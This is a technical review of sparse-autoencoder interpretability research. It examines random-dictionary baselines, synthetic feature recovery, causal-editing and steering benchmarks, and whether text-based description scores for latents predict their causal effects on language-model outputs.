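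The random directions in the frozen decoder contain some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. They therefore point more often where the activations vary most. Drawing the directions uniformly instead lowers the variance explained from 57 to 43 per cent.

The two designs, three layers and five restricted versions (counting different random starts separately) give 30 comparisons for each measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for single-latent probing and in 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. "Competitive on some measures" would be a fairer summary than "match".

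### Recovering features that are known

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each data vector from about 20 active features. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and tuned them to the right number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

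When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, both explained 71 per cent of the variance, while BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9 per cent) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7 per cent). Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. Of the four designs tested, only TopK did not fail in this way.

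The 9 per cent figure is less damning than it looks because some features are much more common than others. The rarest are active in about one vector in 300,000 and the most common in about one in 16. Given the distribution used, the most common 9 per cent of features should account for almost 60 per cent of all activity, so an SAE that recovered only those would already capture most of it. The result with equally common features is harder to excuse, because reconstruction was good even though the SAE recovered almost none of the right directions.

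But this artificial task may be harder than the real one. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1, and we compare the resulting vector with each of the 3,200 true directions. Interference between features has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so around 40 inactive features will look at least as strong as a typical active one. With 73,728 random features in 2,304 dimensions and 160 active at once, as in the Gemma SAEs, the same calculation gives about five such inactive features. Korznikov and colleagues say more realistic data would only make the task harder, because real features are correlated. They may be right about correlations, but interference between features is also unusually high in their data.

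Results on other artificial data are mixed. On SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues found that the average cosine between true features and learned directions was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three designs. Chanin tested 35 SAEs of five designs, including those three, on the same benchmark and reports averages of 0.56 to 0.79. The two studies match latents to features differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. TopK's advantage didn't appear on Gemma, where its partly random versions again stayed close to the fully trained one.

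### Why a causal test can also fail

One might expect a causal test to expose random directions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, introduced the benchmark behind the causal-editing scores. A successful edit might make the network place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{cause} + \text{isolation}),$$

where cause is the share of intended changes that succeed and isolation is the share of other answers that stay the same. An edit that does nothing has a cause of about 0 and an isolation of about 1, so it scores about 0.5.

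At layer 12 of Gemma, the constrained decoder scored 0.728 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.720. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.04 to 0.05, so this difference isn't evidence that either is better. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, only slightly better than doing nothing. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.512 at layer 19 and 0.533 on Llama. Hardly any version could make the edits at those two layers, so close scores there are barely informative.

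The tie at layer 12 needs another explanation, and the way the benchmark chooses latents probably provides it. In SAEBench's version, a program encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects a set $S$ of latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The edit to the activation vector is

$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in S}\big(z_j^{\text{Tokyo}} - z_j^{\text{Paris}}\big)\,d_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$ and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. If the mask selects everything, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two reconstructions. Any dictionary that reconstructs both vectors well can then carry over what the network represents about Tokyo, including its country, whatever the individual directions mean. The mask only has to learn which latents to leave out so that the language stays French.

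Many poor directions can also add up to a fairly good one. With 160 latents active on each city, a mask can select from up to 320 directions for a pair of cities. Suppose these directions are random and contribute equally, and the mask keeps the half that have a positive cosine with some target direction. Their sum has a cosine of about 0.21 with the target, ten times the typical value for one random direction. A real mask is less flexible because it must work for many pairs of cities, but the constrained decoder also has learned components, not only random ones.

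The original RAVEL experiments suggest that a trained mask can achieve much of the score without an SAE. On Llama 2 7B, masks trained over the network's own neurons scored 52.2 per cent on unseen entities and 49.8 per cent on unseen prompts. An SAE scored 48.6 and 46.8 per cent, but a simple classifier, rather than a mask trained on the effects of edits, chose its latents. Huang and colleagues conclude that methods trained on the desired result of an edit have a large advantage.

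RAVEL does detect some kinds of damage, such as Chanin's shuffling of the decoder, which ruins the reconstruction by separating each latent from the direction its encoder learned to use. In the constrained SAE, the encoder and decoder learned to work together, so a mask can still select useful combinations of latents. Testing whether a single latent has the effect its description suggests requires a separate experiment that changes latents one at a time.

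### Other comparisons with random dictionaries

Results from other random dictionaries depend on the task. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses SAE latents to detect whether a network has gone through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). A random encoder of the same size and sparsity detected the fine-tuning just as well as the trained SAE. The paper therefore attributes the signature to the activations rather than to the SAE.

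In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studies predictions about clinical trials, random directions scored well below SAE latents on a test based on their descriptions, even when the comparison used equal numbers of each. But this random dictionary was a weaker baseline than the frozen encoder because it had no learned thresholds, so about half of its directions were active on every token.

*SAE-Audit* also checks scores that only count how often a latent fires on text written to fit its name. When the test used passages written for a different latent's name, neurons and random directions still scored 36 to 66 per cent, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for SAE latents. A unit that fires on almost anything will seem to match its description unless the test also includes text it should not fire on.

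*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for image models with an untrained one, using pictures with known concepts. For the untrained SAE, one measure fell to nearly zero, two others hardly changed, and another was higher than for the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their partly random versions alongside any new SAE design and comparing their scores with the new design's on each measure separately. For the automated score, the comparison with the frozen-encoder version is the most informative, because only that version fixes in advance the directions that determine when the latents fire.

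## Whether high-scoring latents affect the output

Researchers test whether a network uses a latent by changing the latent's value and observing the output, or by calculating from the weights how its decoder direction should affect the output. A text-based score can't replace these tests, because it would stay the same if later layers ignored the latent. It could still predict their results if the latents that are easiest to describe are also the ones the network relies on. The evidence for this is mixed, and the link between score and effect looks weak for individual latents.

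### Removing a latent, forcing it on and reading its weights

Bricken and colleagues applied three methods to their one-layer model. In the first, ablation, they run a passage through the model as far as the MLP and remove the latent's contribution from each activation vector:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The model then finishes its computation from $x'$. If the actual next token becomes less likely, the latent was helping the model predict it. The researchers subtract from the original vector instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's errors don't affect the comparison.

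In one Arabic passage, ablating the Arabic-script latent made every Arabic token less likely and the full stop more likely. Across passages, the effect was larger where the latent was more active. Ablation can also explain firing that looks like a mistake. A latent for DNA sequences fires on the characters "'-" in "5'-TCT", which are not DNA but come just before it. Ablating the latent makes the model worse at predicting that DNA. A scorer given only the description "DNA sequences" might not predict that the latent fires there.

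The second method, pinning, holds a latent at a high value while the model generates text. Researchers call this steering when they use it to control a model. Bricken and colleagues prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10 and pinned the Arabic-script latent at the highest value they had observed. They report that text generated with pinned latents matches their interpretations of those latents.

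The third method needs no text. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. In a one-layer model, a latent's direct push on the logits is roughly

$$w_i = d_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,W_{\text{unembed}},$$

where $W_{\text{down}}$ writes the MLP's activations to the residual stream and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the stream into logits. (The full calculation also approximates a normalisation step.) The entries of $w_i$ are the latent's logit weights. For the DNA latent, the highest belong to tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC".

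Logit weights can overstate a latent's importance. Adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 20, which turns odds of 1 to 10 into 2 to 1 but leaves a token with odds of one in a million very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues note that this could happen if a latent fires only where other latents rule out the tokens it promotes. For the latents they studied closely, ablation confirmed the effects expected from the logit weights.

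### Effects as evidence about the network

Bricken and colleagues use these effects to address the concern that latents merely reflect the text. SAE training never uses the matrices that come after the MLP, so if a latent fires on Arabic and also promotes Arabic tokens, SAE training can't have produced the match. They conclude that interpretable effects must be a property of the model.

One experiment tested how often a latent's description fits the tokens the latent promotes. Claude received the description and 100 tokens, half of them random and half ranked just below the top ten in the latent's logit weights. It judged whether each token could plausibly come next after the latent fired. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The median was 0.74 for latents, 0.53 for neurons and 0.50 for latents from the model with shuffled weights.

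This measure separates the trained model from the shuffled one, which the simulation score did not. But the shuffled model could hardly have scored above chance, because shuffling its output matrices made the promoted tokens random. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the layers before the latent learned anything. Testing that would require randomising only those layers and training the rest of the model to use them.

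The 0.74 also doesn't show how well descriptions of firing predict effects, because Claude saw each latent's top ten promoted tokens as well as the passages when it wrote the descriptions. It could have guessed "DNA sequences" from "AGT" and "GCC" without reading any passage, and that description would probably fit the next fifty tokens too. The neurons' descriptions had the same advantage but scored only 0.53, so the latents' promoted tokens must at least have more in common with one another than the neurons' do. Hiding the promoted tokens from Claude would show how well descriptions based only on the passages predict effects.

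The argument is also weaker for an SAE trained on the residual stream. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. If a latent for "told" has a decoder direction close to the embedding of "told", its highest logit weight will probably be for "told". This could happen even with random weights, because a random vector has a much larger dot product with itself than with other random vectors. A latent that fires on "the" in machine-learning text and promotes "dataset" is better evidence of learning, because the network has to connect two different words.

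### Scoring a description by its effects

The ablation score of Bills and colleagues tests a description by putting the activations it predicts back into the network. Let $m(x)$ be the network's next-token probabilities on a text $x$. Let $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ be the probabilities when simulated activations replace those of neuron $n$, and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ the probabilities when the neuron's average activation replaces them everywhere. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

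$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

AvgJSD is the average, over the text's tokens, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that changes the output as much as the constant average does.

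The ablation score measures what fraction of a neuron's effect on the output the simulation preserves, regardless of how large that effect is. Suppose that replacing a neuron's activations with their average changes the output by 0.004, and replacing them with simulated activations changes it by 0.001. The score is 0.75. If another neuron has a tenth of the influence, with changes of 0.0004 and 0.0001, its score is also 0.75.

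Atkinson and Feucht report that the correlation score, which takes less compute, is a reasonable proxy for this one. Both scores use the same simulated activations, so their agreement doesn't mean that neurons with high scores have large effects. Bills and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions leave out what a neuron does. A neuron that fires on full stops could signal that a capital letter comes next or add one to a count of sentences.

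One could also replace the activations of every latent in a layer with predicted ones, which would show how much of the layer the descriptions explain together. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on one passage of 4,096 tokens.

Paulo and colleagues drop the simulated activations and test a description of the effect itself. Their intervention score compares text that the model generates with and without a change to the latent:

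$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big].$$

For each prompt $x$, $i$ is a continuation generated with the intervention and $g$ is one generated without it. The scorer's prompt is a continuation followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and $p$ is the probability the scorer assigns to the description $z$ as the end of that sentence. If the average log-probability of "words about reputation" is −12 with the intervention and −15 without it, $S$ is 3, so the intervention makes the description about 20 times as likely.

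A strong enough intervention can make almost any latent look interpretable. If researchers push until the model repeats a single word, that word is an excellent description of the result. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, defined as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\sigma$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those under the intervention. For each latent, a search program adjusts the size of the intervention until $\sigma$ is within about 10 per cent of a chosen value.

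Each latent was tested on 40 prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the latent fired. The explainer wrote its description from the next tokens that the intervention made more likely on ten of these prompts. The other 30 were used for scoring, with continuations of up to eight tokens. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than those of a completely random SAE, and real descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled among latents. Scores for trained latents rose in later layers, probably because these layers are closer to the output, but random latents had no describable effect even there.

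In layer 32, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. This suggests that latents whose firing is easy to describe are no more likely to have effects that are easy to describe. The two scores apply to different descriptions of the same latent, so the correlation doesn't mean that good descriptions of firing predict effects badly. There was little correlation at early layers or at layer 41.

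Fixing $\sigma$ also hides how much researchers have to raise a latent's activation. If the network barely responds to the latent, the search may raise its activation far above any value it reaches on real text. The intervention score therefore shows that a latent *can* have a describable effect, but not that it has one at its normal strength.

### High-scoring neurons and the concepts they describe

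The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL neurons by Huang and colleagues was the first large test of whether high-scoring descriptions predict effects. All the descriptions they sampled had high simulation scores (0.8 or above), yet many were wrong about when the neurons fired. The correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1, although the narrow range of scores makes any relationship hard to detect.

The causal test used concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27 per cent of all the neurons' descriptions. Each concept had tasks that the network could already do, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" for locations. The researchers then replaced some neurons' values with those from a prompt about another country and checked whether the network named that country's capital.

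One study ranked the neurons in a layer by how strongly GPT-4's descriptions and scores linked them to a concept, then replaced the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent, and larger shares up to the whole layer. On most tasks, using this ranking to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing them at random, though descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better.

Another ranking predicted causal effects much better. It favoured neurons that were highly active on words for the concept and less active on other words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. This ranking also used only activations on text, so activations can predict effects even though GPT-4's descriptions and scores did not. However, it had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote its descriptions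 from general text.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the network's behaviour as predicted. Even with the better ranking, they selected hundreds of neurons. SAEs are supposed to avoid this problem by giving each concept its own latent, so the result for neurons doesn't directly apply to latents.

### Descriptions written from the output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well descriptions of SAE latents captured when the latents fire and how they affect the output. They compared descriptions from three sources: the passages that most activate a latent, the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, and the tokens whose logits change most when the latent is amplified on 32 random prompts. They sampled 40 latents per layer from each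 SAE, 9,600 in total across Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. They also tested neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama.

In the firing test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the latent more strongly on average than the other five. In the effect test, the model under study continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers hold the latent at each of four increasing values. A judge receives these texts along with two sets made by amplifying other random latents, and picks the set that fits the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

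Descriptions from passages did better on the firing test, and the other two kinds generally did better on the effect test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 per cent. For Gemma 2, descriptions that combined passages with output information beat the best single source by 6 to 10 per cent on both tests. The usual way of writing descriptions therefore leaves out information about effects that takes little compute to obtain, since logit weights require only one matrix multiplication.

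One latent shows what a description from a single source can miss. It fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the idea of war. Only the two facts together show that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions from passages with descriptions from logit weights for 100 latents in *Gemma Scope*:

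| How the two descriptions were related | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They were similar | 41% |
| They covered different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The description from logit weights was more general | 23% |
| They had no clear relation | 13% |

The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement may be less common among latents in general. The effect test is also fairly easy. Two random latents will usually have little to do with the description, so a broad label can be enough to pick the right set. Random non-firing passages cause the same weakness in detection.

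Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output information to find text that activates "dead" latents, which had never fired on the text in a public database. They generated about 1,600 prompts from the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the dead latents fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9 per cent of dead MLP latents. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, which may explain much of this. If a residual-stream latent's direction resembles a token's embedding, the latent will both promote that token and tend to fire on it.

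An explainer can also work from the model's internal state instead of example passages or promoted tokens. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activation vectors into text, so an explainer can use translations of the vectors on which a latent fires. These may reveal an abstract property that isn't apparent from the words in the passages. Detection and fuzzing would still test the description against passages, so a correct description of what the latent represents could score badly.

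### Whether text-based scores predict steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score is high if the latent captures a pattern in the input text, and the output score is high if the latent has an understandable effect on the model's output. Few latents score high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that need labelled examples.

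Their input score differs from the usual automated interpretability score, but the result is some of the most direct evidence that the latents whose firing is easy to interpret are often not the ones whose effect is easy to interpret. The structure of an SAE allows this. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that represents it, because detection also requires telling the concept apart from similar ones.

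*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025) examines this question for whole SAEs. It uses 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's interpretability score is the SAEBench average over 1,000 of its latents. To test steering, the researchers sampled 100 of those latents per SAE and added a multiple of each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it answered ten instructions. They chose the best of six strengths on five of the instructions and calculated the final score on the other five.

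A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the latent's concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is 0 if any rating is 0. The concept comes from the description of the latent's firing, so this is a test of whether that description also fits the effect.

In the study, Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This statistic is roughly the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.298 means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score would also be better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs of these SAEs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

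Part of that link may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average $\tau_b$ was only 0.165, and its interval included zero. The coefficient was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, so the trend is uncertain.

A comparison of SAE averages can't show whether a high-scoring latent steers better than a low-scoring one from the same SAE. But the study's attempts to choose better latents show how unreliable most of them are for steering:

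| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

An answer's steering score is at least 1 unless one of its ratings is 0. Assuming the study combines the ratings separately for each answer, an average of 0.133 means that at least 87 per cent of answers were rated 0 on concept, instruction or fluency. Even with the best selection method, at least 60 per cent were.

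The method in the last row ignores descriptions. It measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{normal}}), \qquad C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j.$$

Latents with a large change in either direction are better candidates for steering. This suggests that steering often fails because amplifying the latent does very little, whatever its description. The improvement in steering may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers tried several groups of latents and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

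The study also concludes that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after selection, with a $\tau_b$ of −0.069. But this coefficient measures how interpretability relates to the percentage improvement from selection, not to how well the selected latents steer. An SAE that was already good at steering has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best.

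*From Input to Output* tests a filter that uses descriptions of what makes a latent fire and how it affects the output. A language model reads the descriptions and their scores, then judges whether the latent is suitable for steering. On 500 pairs of concepts and *Gemma Scope* latents, this filter improved the steering score by 23.2 per cent over no filter, averaged over different shares of pairs kept. It beat the output-score filter by 30.5 per cent. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter, although the same filter raised steering scores by more than 70 per cent in the study of 90 SAEs. The benefit evidently depends on the latents and on how many the filter keeps.

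### What changing one latent can miss

Steering and ablation can give conflicting results about whether a latent matters. Ablation tests whether the network relies on the latent at its normal strength in a given passage. Steering often sets the latent to a high value on every token, including many on which it would never fire. Such activation vectors may never have occurred in training, so the network's response may not resemble how it normally uses the latent.

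Ablating one latent can also understate its role when other latents have the same effect. Suppose that two latents each add 3 to the logit of "le", and that without them "le" would be as likely as all other tokens combined. The probability of "le" is then 0.998 with both latents, 0.953 with one and 0.500 with neither. Someone who tested the latents one at a time might conclude that neither matters much, because removing either one lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by about 50.

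Such overlap is likely in large dictionaries, which split broad latents into narrower ones with similar effects. The three latents for base64 strings, for example, have similar decoder directions. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to its predictions. The dictionary therefore captures much of what the layer does, even if most latents have small effects on their own.

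Testing latents in groups can mislead because a group chosen for its effect can work well even if its members are unremarkable, as already seen with RAVEL and partly random SAEs. A fairer test would group latents by their descriptions before measuring any effects, then compare ablating each group with removing the same amount of activity along random directions. If groups with high text-based scores had larger and more specific effects than groups with low scores, the scores would be evidence of causal use.
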